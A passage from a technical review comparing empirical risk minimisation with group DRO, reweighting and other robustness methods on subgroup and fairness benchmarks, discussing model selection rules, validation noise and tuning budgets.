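| 60.0 | Sagawa and colleagues | 300 epochs, default penalty of 0.0001 | Fixed settings |
| 63.7 | Sagawa and colleagues | Best of three penalties | Worst-group validation accuracy |
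| 69.1 | Yang and colleagues (SubpopBench) | Best of 16 random settings | Worst-class validation accuracy, no group labels |
| 77.9 | To and colleagues | 300 epochs with random crops and flips | Unclear whether they used group labels |
| 85.5 | Idrissi and colleagues | Best of 50 random settings, up to 360 epochs | Worst-group validation accuracy |

The two lowest scores come from experiments on regularisation and were not meant as strong baselines. Training for one epoch in batches of 128 images updates the weights only 38 times.

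Group labels for validation do not by themselves explain the 85.5%. Sagawa and colleagues also used them, to choose a penalty and a stopping point, and gained only 3.7 points over their default settings. Idrissi and colleagues also searched over the learning rate and batch size. Their best ERM setting used batches of 4 images instead of 128 and a learning rate of 0.0001 instead of 0.001. It trained for about 257 epochs, with roughly 27 times as many updates as the default run of Sagawa and colleagues. A random search changes all the settings at once, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered most.

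To and colleagues list their baseline as needing no group labels, but they also write that they tuned by worst-group accuracy. They may mean worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any class, which Yang and colleagues use when there are no group labels.

The choice of baseline strongly affects how good the alternatives look. Group DRO beat ERM by 27.7 points in the search by Sagawa and colleagues (91.4% against 63.7%) and by 1.6 points in the search by Idrissi and colleagues (87.1% against 85.5%). Group DRO's score differed by only 4.3 points between the two studies, so most of the change in the gap came from ERM.

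*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) reports 84.2% for ERM's worst group on Waterbirds. This figure is not in the table because the paper's groups are the two backgrounds, not the four pairings of bird and background. About 78% of the test images on each background show landbirds, so a network that recognised 95% of the landbirds on land but only half of the waterbirds there would still score 85% on land.

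Their other results also limit how high the usual measure, accuracy on the worst of the four groups, can be. For each kind of bird, they measure the difference in the network's accuracy between the two backgrounds, and the average over the two kinds is 33.5 points. At least one kind must have a difference at least that large, so worst-group accuracy is at most about 66.5%.

### Selection by average accuracy

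Choosing a model by its average validation accuracy favours the majority for the same reason that ERM does. Suppose a validation set has the same group proportions as the Waterbirds training set, with 95% of the images in the two large groups. One network gets 99% right in the large groups and 50% in the small ones, while another gets 97% and 85%. Their average accuracies are 96.6% and 96.4%, so this rule selects the first network, even though it is 35 points worse on the small groups.

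Idrissi and colleagues compared two model selection rules on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. When they selected models by average instead of worst-group validation accuracy, ERM's mean worst-group test accuracy fell by 15.6 points, from 73.5% to 57.9%. Switching from ERM to group DRO gained only 7.0 points when they selected by worst-group accuracy. Selecting by average accuracy also lowered group DRO's score by 14.9 points and group subsampling's by 10.4, which put subsampling ahead of group DRO.

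Idrissi and colleagues attribute the 15.6-point loss to having no group labels in the validation data, but a developer without group labels can use criteria other than average accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared several stopping rules for training that need only class labels. The table gives each rule's loss in worst-group test accuracy relative to the best possible stopping point, averaged over many training methods.

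| Stop at the highest | Mean loss over six datasets | CelebA | CheXpert (chest X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Balanced accuracy (mean over classes) | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Worst-class F1 | 5.1 | 13.4 | 5.4 |
| AUROC | 8.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 |

The 15.0 points for overall accuracy from Yang and colleagues are close to the 15.6 from Idrissi and colleagues, but the two figures measure different things. Yang and colleagues varied only the stopping point, while Idrissi and colleagues also varied the hyperparameters. The six datasets used by Yang and colleagues also do not include Waterbirds.

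Worst-class accuracy probably works well as a selection rule because the worst group often belongs to a rare class. Only 15% of CelebA's training photographs show blond people, including the smallest group, blond men. A network that does badly on blond men tends to do badly on blond people in general. But blond women outnumber blond men by more than 16 to 1, so accuracy on the class is an imperfect guide to accuracy on blond men, and the rule still loses 5.0 points on CelebA. If the worst group were a small part of a large class, worst-class accuracy would barely reflect its errors.

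The selection rule also matters less when the groups are large. Tan and colleagues choose their ERM baseline by its distance from an ideal point. If $u_a$ is the best accuracy that any candidate reached on group $a$, they pick the model $f$ with the smallest

$$\sqrt{\sum_a \big(u_a - \mathrm{acc}_a(f)\big)^2}$$

Compared with choosing the model with the highest overall AUROC, a selection rule that counts every group equally, whatever its size, raised the worse group's AUROC by 1.1 points on skin-lesion images grouped by patient age. On the other six datasets, the worse group's score changed by 0.1 points or less, and on Waterbirds both rules gave the same result. The groups in these datasets are large, and a group's accuracy covers all its labels, so a model that does badly on one group usually has a noticeably lower average too.

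### Which training choices matter most

Tan and colleagues studied the training of ERM as part of NH-Fair, a benchmark of seven image datasets with groups based on sex, race, age, skin type or, for Waterbirds, background. Starting from a pretrained ResNet18, they compared four optimisers, six batch sizes and four network depths. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) uses one step size for all weights, while Adam, AdamW and Adagrad adapt it for each weight.

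The study used five measures on each dataset: overall performance, performance on the worse group, the gap between groups, and scores for equalised odds and demographic parity. For each measure, it compared how much the results varied across optimisers, batch sizes and depths. The optimiser caused the largest variation in 23 of the 35 cases, but no optimiser was best everywhere. On Facet, where the task is to tell whether a face is visible, the accuracy gap between men and women was 4.2 points with Adam and 6.8 with AdamW. On images of skin conditions (Fitz17k), AdamW had the smallest gap between lighter and darker skin.

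Some of this variation is noise. On the skin lesion data, the gap between age groups ranged from 3.4 to 5.3 points across optimisers, but repeated runs with the same optimiser had a standard deviation of up to 3.2 points.

Tan and colleagues recommend spending the tuning budget on the optimiser, its learning rate and the choice of pretrained weights. Pretrained weights raised overall performance, especially on small datasets, and did not harm the disadvantaged group, but they did not consistently narrow the gap between groups. The study does not isolate the effect of the learning rate, because its plots vary the learning rate and the weight penalty together. However, Idrissi and colleagues found that their methods were more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting, which supports the advice to tune it.

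According to Tan and colleagues, depth, batch size and weight decay deserve less attention. This is reasonable for the seven datasets together but not for Waterbirds, where moving from a ResNet18 to a ResNet50 cut the average difference between backgrounds from 33.5 to 19.5 points, and reducing the batch size from 1,024 to 128 cut it from 36.0 to 24.3. Both effects are larger than that of the optimiser. The depth result agrees with Pham and colleagues' earlier finding that larger pretrained networks do better on this dataset.

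The measured effect of weight decay depends on the range of penalties tried. Tan and colleagues found that a tuned penalty changed most fairness measures by less than half a point compared with no penalty, but they tried nothing above 0.01. Sagawa and colleagues got 21.3% with a penalty a hundred times that limit. Idrissi and colleagues allowed penalties of up to 1 and found that ERM lost 9.4 points on average when they kept the penalty at 0.0001 and did not stop early.

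Even a long search can miss a better baseline that lies outside its range. Tan and colleagues allowed 100 to 200 trials per method and dataset, but their main comparison used only SGD or Adam, batches of 256 and a ResNet18. Their tuning study shows what this left out on Waterbirds. Adagrad raised accuracy on the worse background from 84.2% to 87.1%, batches of 128 raised it to 87.0%, and a ResNet50 raised it to 88.5%. (Competing methods might gain from the same changes.)

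### Validation sets with few minority examples

Selecting by worst-group accuracy requires enough validation examples from the worst group to measure its accuracy. If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the validation set contains $n$ independent examples from it, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $n = 20$, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.16/20} \approx 0.089$, or 8.9 points. The measured accuracy will usually fall between about 62% and 98%, and a single example changes it by 5 points. Halving the standard error would take 80 examples.

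It is easy to pick the wrong model when a group has few examples. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 80% and 70% on a group, and their errors are independent. On 20 examples from that group, the weaker model scores higher almost one time in five and ties about one time in ten.

A larger search does not help with this, because trying more models makes it more likely that one scores well by luck. Suppose fifty models all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors. There is a 97% chance that at least one of them gets 19 or 20 of the 20 validation examples right, and the search will then select a model that scored 95% or more. In a real search the errors overlap, especially between neighbouring epochs of one run, so the effect is smaller. The test score of the selected model is still unbiased, because it comes from different examples. But when the validation scores are mostly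 noise, using them to select a model is little better than choosing at random.

Taking the minimum over several groups adds a downward bias. If four groups each have 20 examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 71%.

Waterbirds avoids most of this trouble because its validation set is evenly split between backgrounds. The set's 1,199 images include about 130 waterbirds on land, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points at 80% accuracy. If the set had the same proportions as the training data, it would include only about 14, and the standard error would be 10.7 points. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier with such a set. A developer who splits the available data at random would get one like it. The 85.5% in the table therefore depends on a validation set that few applications would have.

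Moving data from the training set to the validation set leaves less for training. For MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues used 20% of the data for validation and 30% for testing, instead of the usual 5% each, so that they could measure performance on the rare groups. This cut the training share from about 90% to 50%.

Test sets can have the same problem. Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% for ERM on CelebA, with a standard error of 3.7 points from the limited number of test photographs alone. NICO++, a SubpopBench dataset, is a more extreme case. It has 360 groups, from 60 classes and 6 attributes, and its validation set has about 24 images per group on average. In SubpopBench's NICO++ results, one method scores exactly 25.0% on its worst group and two others score 33.3%, all with no variation over three runs. To and colleagues report 50.0% for their own method, also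 with no variation. Such simple fractions suggest that the worst group has only a handful of test images. If so, the difference between 33.3% and 50.0% may be only one or two images.

### What a fair comparison requires

ERM and competing methods need equal search budgets, and small budgets seem to hurt ERM more. In the search by Idrissi and colleagues, the five best ERM settings on Waterbirds ranged from 79.4% to 85.6%, while the five best for group DRO ranged from 86.4% to 88.2%. If 5% of settings give a top result, 16 random trials have a 56% chance of including at least one such setting, and 50 trials have a 92% chance. Researchers who tune a new method carefully but take ERM's settings from earlier work are likely to overstate the new method's improvement.

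Equal tuning budgets are hard to define. Idrissi and colleagues gave every method 50 trials, but Just Train Twice has six settings to tune and ERM only four, so the same number of trials searches its possible settings less thoroughly. Trials also take different amounts of time. The median epoch took 39 minutes with ERM, 74 with Just Train Twice and 5 with group subsampling, so a fixed amount of computing time could cover far more settings for subsampling than for the other two. Sagawa and colleagues addressed a similar problem by testing their adjustment for group size at only one penalty, which limited the number of extra settings tried for group DRO.

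A fair comparison also requires that methods have equal access to group labels, in validation as well as in training. This is easy to overlook when copying scores between papers. An 86.1% from Idrissi and colleagues appears in To and colleagues' table of Waterbirds results without group labels. The method samples the classes equally often and does not need group labels for training, but Idrissi and colleagues used them to select the model. Comparing the 86.1% with SubpopBench's 69.1% for ERM would suggest a gain of 17 points, but the method led ERM by 0.6 points when Idrissi and colleagues selected both models by the same rule.

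A paper should state its selection rule, including the score it maximises, how it defines the groups, and whether the rule sets the hyperparameters, the stopping point or both, because "tuned on validation data" covers rules whose results can differ by 15 points. A fair comparison also requires the same pretrained weights, as the ERM++ results showed for unseen domains.

Repeated runs are necessary because training is random. ERM's score of 69.1% in SubpopBench has a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three runs, so the mean has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The 77.9% reported by To and colleagues has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The 8.8-point gap between the two baselines is probably real, but three runs of each could not reliably detect a 3-point difference, and many published improvements are no larger.

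## Results on benchmarks of subgroup accuracy

Two large comparisons gave ERM and competing methods equal tuning budgets and scored them by worst-group accuracy. In both, several of the competing methods beat ERM on average, and much of their advantage came from datasets with a rare class.

### Four standard datasets

Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments. They used group labels to select every model, including those trained without them. Their balancing methods reweight or subsample either the classes or the groups. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

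| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
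| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the highest mean because of MultiNLI, where it beats every other method by at least 8.4 points. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI differs because its spurious correlation is mild. Only about 7% of its sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a network has to learn other features. Balancing the groups by subsampling removes the correlation but keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 training pairs. Group DRO can shift weight between groups without equalising them. This explanation is a conjecture, but the high score is reliable, because Sagawa and colleagues had earlier reached 77.7% with group DRO.

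Much of the problem is class imbalance. In CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, the smallest group belongs to a rare class, so weighting the classes equally also helps that group. On CelebA, this raises the share of blond men in training from 0.9% to 2.9%. Across the four datasets, class reweighting gained 2.7 points over ERM and group reweighting gained 4.9, so class labels alone provided more than half of the benefit.

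The three classes in MultiNLI are almost the same size, so balancing them changes very little. Class subsampling discards only 309 training pairs, yet it scored 2.7 points below ERM and 3.1 below class reweighting. Nearly identical methods can evidently score about three points apart. By that standard, ERM is close to the best methods on Waterbirds but well behind on CivilComments.

The ranking also depends on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only the weakest weight penalty and no early stopping, group subsampling lost 1.5 points on average, group DRO 10.3 and group reweighting 12.0. Group subsampling then led group DRO by about seven points. This fits the theory that weights lose their effect once a network can fit every example, whereas subsampling keeps its effect because the network never trains on the discarded examples.

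Results on the WILDS benchmark also suggest that class imbalance contributes to ERM's low worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. Koh and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 56.0% for ERM, 65.6% for CORAL, 66.3% for IRM and 70.0% for group DRO. Their versions of CORAL and IRM also sampled the groups equally often, so the gains may not come from the invariance penalties. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, with no other change to ERM, raised its worst-group accuracy to 69.2%.

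### SubpopBench

Yang and colleagues built SubpopBench to test whether such gains extend to other kinds of subpopulation shift. They compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and trained more than 10,000 models. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings and ran the best one three times.

They repeated the comparison with different amounts of group information. When there are no group labels, methods that need them treat each class as a group. Group DRO then minimises the loss on the worst class, and last-layer retraining balances the classes in the validation data. A related method, classifier retraining, refits the final layer on balanced training data. The table gives each method's average score over the 12 datasets.

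| Group labels available for | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | Classifier retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.9 | 63.6 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 66.1 |
| Validation only | 60.5 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 65.8 |
| Training and validation | 62.0 | 70.8 | 69.6 | 67.8 | 70.4 |

The last row is optimistic for every method, because Yang and colleagues selected those models by worst-group accuracy on the test set.

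The summary's figures for two datasets also distort the averages. For Living17, the summary gives ERM's average accuracy (27.7%) instead of its worst-group accuracy (5.7%). For CXRMultisite, a set of chest X-rays, it gives 50.1% for ERM, whereas the detailed results give 0.0%. If both datasets are excluded, the averages without group labels are 64.1% for ERM, 68.3% for group DRO and 70.8% for last-layer retraining, so the order stays the same.

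The next table gives worst-group accuracy on the other ten datasets, without group labels. "Class" and "attribute" mean class imbalance and attribute imbalance, and "absent" means that some attributes never occur in the training data.

| Dataset | Kinds of shift | ERM | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Class, attribute | 41.7 | 74.7 | 75.8 |
| Waterbirds | Spurious, class, attribute | 69.1 | 73.1 | 89.0 |
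| CelebA | Spurious, class | 57.6 | 68.3 | 73.7 |
| MIMICNotes | Class | 80.4 | 83.7 | 80.2 |
| MetaShift | Spurious | 82.1 | 83.1 | 81.4 |
| CivilComments | Class, attribute | 63.2 | 61.5 | 64.4 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute | 66.4 | 64.1 | 63.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute | 68.6 | 67.4 | 67.1 |
| NICO++ | Class, attribute, absent | 35.0 | 31.1 | 38.0 |
| ImageNetBG | Absent | 76.8 | 76.4 | 74.4 |

Last-layer retraining's entire lead over ERM comes from CheXpert, Waterbirds and CelebA. On the other seven datasets, it averages half a point below ERM. Group DRO depends even more on a single dataset, CheXpert, which provides more than three quarters of its total gain.

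CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are both chest X-ray datasets in which the model predicts whether an X-ray shows any disease, with groups based on race and sex. The larger class makes up about 90% of CheXpert but only about 60% of MIMIC-CXR. Balancing the classes raised worst-group accuracy by more than 30 points on CheXpert, while on MIMIC-CXR none of the 16 alternatives beat ERM by more than 0.1 points.

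On NICO++, only two methods scored above ERM. A class-balanced loss scored 0.6 points higher, and last-layer retraining scored 3.0 points higher, which is less than the standard deviation of ERM's score (4.1).

Class balancing can raise the mean accuracy over classes without removing a spurious correlation. In CXRMultisite, a pneumonia detection task, 90% of the pneumonia cases come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients from another. Only 1.7% of the test images show pneumonia, so ERM reached 98.3% accuracy by labelling every image as healthy. Classifier retraining with balanced classes raised the mean accuracy over the two classes from 50.0% to 90.2%, but worst-group accuracy only reached 1.1%. A classifier that recognised the hospital instead of the disease would have roughly these accuracies. With group labels for training, the best method reached a worst-group accuracy of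 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points.

Some gains appear only when group labels are available for model selection. On CivilComments, Yang and colleagues found that training on class-balanced samples beat ERM by 5.0 points when they had group labels for validation, but scored 2.2 points below ERM when they did not. The 6.2-point gain that Idrissi and colleagues found for class reweighting on this dataset also relied on group labels for validation.

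Better pretraining can close much of the gap on Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues trained a ViT-B from three sets of supervised weights. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 49.4% after pretraining on ImageNet, 69.9% after ImageNet-21K (14 million images) and 82.7% after SWAG (3.6 billion Instagram photographs with hashtags). Last-layer retraining's lead over ERM shrank from 31.8 to 5.9 points. On CheXpert, the same change of weights reduced that lead only from 31.1 to 18.8 points. Better pretraining can help a network recognise birds, but it does not correct a strong bias towards the common class.

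### The cost in precision

Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is the lowest precision of any class. A class's precision is the share of the examples a model assigns to that class that actually belong to it.

On CheXpert, they give these results for models selected with group labels:

| Measure | ERM | Group DRO |
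|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 41.7 | 75.1 |
| Average accuracy | 88.6 | 79.0 |
| Worst-case precision | 42.3 | 28.5 |
| AUROC | 85.4 | 86.3 |
| Calibration error | 5.0 | 22.0 |

AUROC, which does not depend on a decision threshold, hardly changed, so group DRO seems mainly to have made the model more likely to predict the rare class. ERM with a different threshold might have achieved much of the gain.

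In CheXpert, the rare class is "no finding", an X-ray without signs of disease. With a 90%/10% class split, the reported accuracies imply that ERM missed disease in about 7% of the X-rays that showed it, while group DRO missed it in about 21%. But group DRO correctly cleared about 80% of the healthy X-rays, compared with 47% for ERM. ERM could therefore be the better choice for a hospital that wants to avoid missing disease, even though group DRO has better worst-group accuracy.

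Worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision improved together in Yang and colleagues' Waterbirds results, although they call the trade-off between the two fundamental. Without group labels, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% and worst-case precision from 60.7% to 78.3%, and reduced the calibration error from 12.9 to 6.9. Reducing a network's reliance on the background can make it better at recognising both kinds of bird. The trade-off is more likely when a method mostly moves the threshold between a common class and a rare one.

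### Scarce data and extreme imbalance

The standard datasets have at least 56 training images in their smallest group, and often more than a thousand. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) tested far smaller groups. Most of its tasks had 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training and two validation images in each minority group.

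They used five image datasets, four of them in two versions, which made nine tasks. The spurious features were the background brightness of synthetic squares, a watermark on photographs of faces, sex in a hair-colour task, the hospital in Camelyon17, and the size of ovarian follicles. The follicle dataset was larger and less imbalanced, with 93 training images in its smallest group. For each task, they trained a ResNet-18 from random weights with ERM and then tried to correct it in five ways:

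- **Last-layer retraining** used a balanced subset of the training images, which left only 32 images in most tasks.
- **Group DRO** continued training the whole network, with a strong weight penalty.
- **P-ClArC** estimates the direction in feature space that represents the spurious feature, and removes that component from every image's features.
- **RR-ClArC** estimates the same direction but leaves the features in place, and penalises the network if its output changes along it.
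- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation** edits images until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If not, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

The table gives averages over the nine tasks, calculated from the published scores. The first four corrections had the true group labels.

| Method | Mean accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy | Tasks where the worst group improved |
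|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected ERM | 64.7 | 22.3 | – |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8 | 35.8 | 8 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 | 8 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 | 9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 | 9 |
| Counterfactual distillation | 84.1 | 63.4 | 8 |

ERM often failed almost completely on new examples from small groups whose training examples it had memorised. In the version of the squares task with two minority groups, it fitted every training image but classified only 1.8% of new images from the worst group correctly. Counterfactual distillation raised this to 88.3%. But in one version of the Camelyon17 task, counterfactual distillation lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while group DRO raised it to 75.6%.

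Counterfactual distillation had an important advantage in this comparison because its teacher was a network that Delzer and Bender had trained on balanced data, as a stand-in for a human expert. No other method received this extra information. The experiment therefore shows that expert feedback can be very useful, but not that counterfactual distillation would beat the other methods if they had the same information.

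Delzer and Bender's results probably understate how well last-layer retraining would work in normal use. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend fitting the new layer to images that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that no method would receive extra data. On the follicle images, where the balanced subset was much larger, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, more than any other method did.

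With only two validation images, a minority group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender consider model selection inherently unreliable in this setting. They selected the uncorrected networks by overall validation accuracy and most of the corrected ones by mean group accuracy, so the gains include some benefit from a better selection rule. This benefit is unlikely to explain the largest gains.

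The true group labels were another advantage that a developer might not have. Delzer and Bender tried to recover them by clustering heatmaps of the image features that the network relied on. This failed on four of the nine tasks. On the follicle images it produced usable but imperfect labels. With these labels, RR-ClArC's mean accuracy over groups fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

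### Recent methods without group labels

The newer classifiers that To and colleagues and Gourabathina and colleagues built on SubpopBench's ERM features also show large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA and small gains on MultiNLI. Only Gourabathina and colleagues clearly selected models without group labels. When group labels are used for model selection, To and colleagues' score on MultiNLI comes close to the 76.0% to 78.0% that group DRO reaches when it also uses them for training.

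In October 2026, Kim and colleagues extended this work to tabular foundation models, the kind of pretrained network to which TabPFN belongs. Their method, DR-TFM, needs no true group labels for training or model selection. One version works as follows:

1. Pass the training rows through the pretrained network and record their features.
2. Cluster the features separately within each class, and treat the clusters as groups.
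3. Use group DRO on these groups to adjust a small component that controls which labelled examples the network attends to. Everything else stays fixed.

For the latest version of TabPFN, this changes 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model. A second version trains against mixtures of predictions that the network makes from different subsets of the data.

In the earlier simulated example with two large and two small groups, DR-TFM raised the voting weight of same-group examples from 23% to 56% for a typical row from a small group, and lowered it from 97% to 64% for a typical row from a large group. This suggests that TabPFN's features already distinguished the groups well enough, and that much of the problem was how the network used them, much as with ERM features on Waterbirds.

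Kim and colleagues report that both versions had substantially higher average worst-group accuracy than TabPFN on five tabular benchmarks, with competitive mean accuracy over groups. Both also beat the other robust methods that do not use group labels. DR-TFM also improved average worst-group accuracy on a census income task, and the version with clustered groups improved it for four other tabular foundation models. These results suggest that a large pretrained model can still perform much worse on some subgroups. The baseline here is TabPFN, whereas SubpopBench uses ERM.

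### Where ERM is nearly enough

Group DRO's results in SubpopBench help explain why some researchers regard ERM as nearly sufficient and others regard it as clearly inferior. The table shows group DRO's lead over ERM, in percentage points, when no group labels are available and when they are available for both training and model selection.

| Dataset | Without group labels | With group labels |
|---|---|---|
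| CheXpert | +33.0 | +24.3 |
| CelebA | +10.7 | +26.4 |
| Waterbirds | +4.0 | +9.5 |
| MIMICNotes | +3.3 | +0.6 |
| MetaShift | +1.0 | +3.0 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.4 | −2.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | −1.2 | +5.5 |
| CivilComments | −1.7 | +6.9 |
| MultiNLI | −2.3 | +9.2 |
| NICO++ | −3.9 | +0.2 |

When classes are strongly imbalanced, ERM at its default threshold is a poor choice for achieving high worst-group accuracy. A developer can improve on it using only class labels, which are always available in supervised learning. Whether the improvement is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is, as the example of missed disease on CheXpert shows.

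Other methods beat ERM under a strong spurious correlation, but the gap depends heavily on the baseline. On CelebA, group DRO led ERM by 26.4 points in SubpopBench and by 7.2 in the more extensive search by Idrissi and colleagues. The case against ERM is strongest when small groups have only a few examples and the network has no pretraining, as in the experiments by Delzer and Bender. When the correlation is milder and the classes are balanced, as in MetaShift, ERM comes within about three points of the best methods.

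Under attribute imbalance, existing methods help mainly when they have group labels. Yang and colleagues conclude that these methods bring little improvement under this shift, which is true of their results without group labels, where the methods could balance only the classes. With group labels, group DRO gained 9.2 points on MultiNLI and 5.5 on MIMIC-CXR. Idrissi and colleagues found a similar gain on MultiNLI, 10.4 points, so selecting models by test accuracy is unlikely to explain the gain on that dataset.

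There is little evidence that reweighting groups or classes helps when some attributes are absent from training. On ImageNetBG, the best of the 16 alternatives beat ERM by only 1.4 points without group labels. Better pretrained weights look more promising. On NICO++, ERM's worst-group accuracy with a ViT-B was 33.3% after pretraining on ImageNet and 50.0% after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, although the worst group may contain only a few test images.

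## Results on benchmarks of demographic fairness

ERM is harder to beat on benchmarks that group people by sex, age, race or skin type than on Waterbirds. Large comparisons on patient records, medical images and photographs have found few methods that reliably improve on it. This is partly because these benchmarks usually define a group by the attribute alone, so each group is fairly large and contains every label. Many also use AUROC, which does not depend on the decision threshold. On CheXpert, for example, group DRO greatly improved worst-group accuracy, but its AUROC hardly improved.

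### Patient records

An early large study of this kind, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), used the records of about 264,000 hospital patients for five prediction tasks. Three tasks were to predict death in hospital, a stay of a week or more, and readmission within 30 days for patients arriving at a Stanford hospital. The other two were to predict death in hospital for intensive care patients in two public databases.

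The researchers divided patients by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity. They compared pooled ERM with separate models for each group, equal sampling of the groups, selection by worst-group performance, and five versions of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), including group DRO. None consistently beat pooled ERM. The improvements were mostly small gains in calibration, for instance for Black patients under equal sampling. When the groups were age bands, DRO worsened predictions of death at the Stanford hospital, especially for younger patients.

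The comparison slightly favoured ERM, because the DRO models reused the network size, learning rate and dropout that had worked best for pooled ERM. Some groups also had too few deaths for a precise comparison. Of the 24,638 Stanford patients aged 18 to 29, about 170 died, leaving roughly 40 deaths in the test set. ERM's AUROC for this group was 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.80).

Pfohl and colleagues concluded that helping a poorly served group may require more data from that group or more informative inputs. They also warned that their results do not show that ERM is sufficient to produce equitable models.

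### Medical images

In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) extended the comparison to medical images. They trained over 7,000 models with eleven algorithms, including ERM, on ten datasets ranging from 110 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. Groups were based on age, sex, race or skin type. The alternatives to ERM included resampling, group DRO, several ways of removing the attribute from the features, and SWAD, a weight-averaging method from domain generalisation.

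ERM left gaps between groups in most of the datasets, but no alternative significantly beat it on overall AUROC, worst-group AUROC or the gap between groups. The same was true when the models were tested on images from a different source, for example when models trained on CheXpert were tested on MIMIC-CXR. Some methods that ranked above ERM on the original source ranked below it on the new one.

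Model selection did make a significant difference. Zong and colleagues compared three selection rules for ERM. The rule that worked best for the worst-performing group discards any model that another model beats for every group, then picks the remaining model with the highest worst-group AUROC. Its average rank across tasks was about 1.5 out of three, compared with about 2.5 for selection by overall performance, and it did not significantly lower overall AUROC. They then used this rule for every algorithm.

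SWAD ranked first on worst-group and overall AUROC, both on the original sources and on new ones, though its lead over ERM was not significant. It sometimes widened the gap between groups because it helped the better-served group more. Zong and colleagues suggest judging diagnostic tools by the worst-off group, since a better diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from another. For scarce resources such as intensive care beds, they give more weight to equality between groups.

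Later studies mostly agree that existing methods struggle to beat ERM on medical images. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) tested several on chest X-rays with increasing age differences between training and test patients. Most had lower AUROC than ERM, including Just Train Twice, which was 2.8 points lower on one dataset and 3.6 on the other. Adversarial training made the scores less dependent on age at first, but much of this benefit disappeared as the shift grew. The paper's own method had the best trade-off.

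Separate models for each group can bring small gains. In three comparisons from *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025), group-specific experts raised the worst group's score by 0.5 to 0.9 points over ERM. Group DRO scored below ERM in two of the three.

### Tabular data

For tabular data about people, the choice of model can matter more than the choice of fairness method. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 kinds of model on eight datasets, using more than 340,000 configurations. The tasks included predicting income, diabetes, reoffending and credit risk. Two binary attributes, usually race and sex, divided each dataset into four groups.

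Tree ensembles such as XGBoost, which minimise an ordinary average loss, matched or beat the robust and fairness methods on all eight datasets. On three of the four largest, XGBoost was significantly better than group DRO in both overall and worst-group accuracy. Two methods had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the trees on one dataset each, but neither difference was significant.

These results do not show that ERM is a better objective than group DRO, because the robust methods all used neural networks, which tend to do worse than trees on tabular data. The robust methods' losses do not work with standard tree training. The fairness methods allow a more direct comparison because Gardner and colleagues also built them on gradient-boosted trees, and adding one did not significantly improve worst-group accuracy.

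Trees also needed less compute and were less sensitive to the selection rule. A search over 12,000 XGBoost settings on the largest dataset took one day on a CPU, while 3,250 runs of one DRO method took 58 GPU-days. When Gardner and colleagues selected models by conditional value at risk instead of accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell sharply for some DRO methods but hardly changed for XGBoost.

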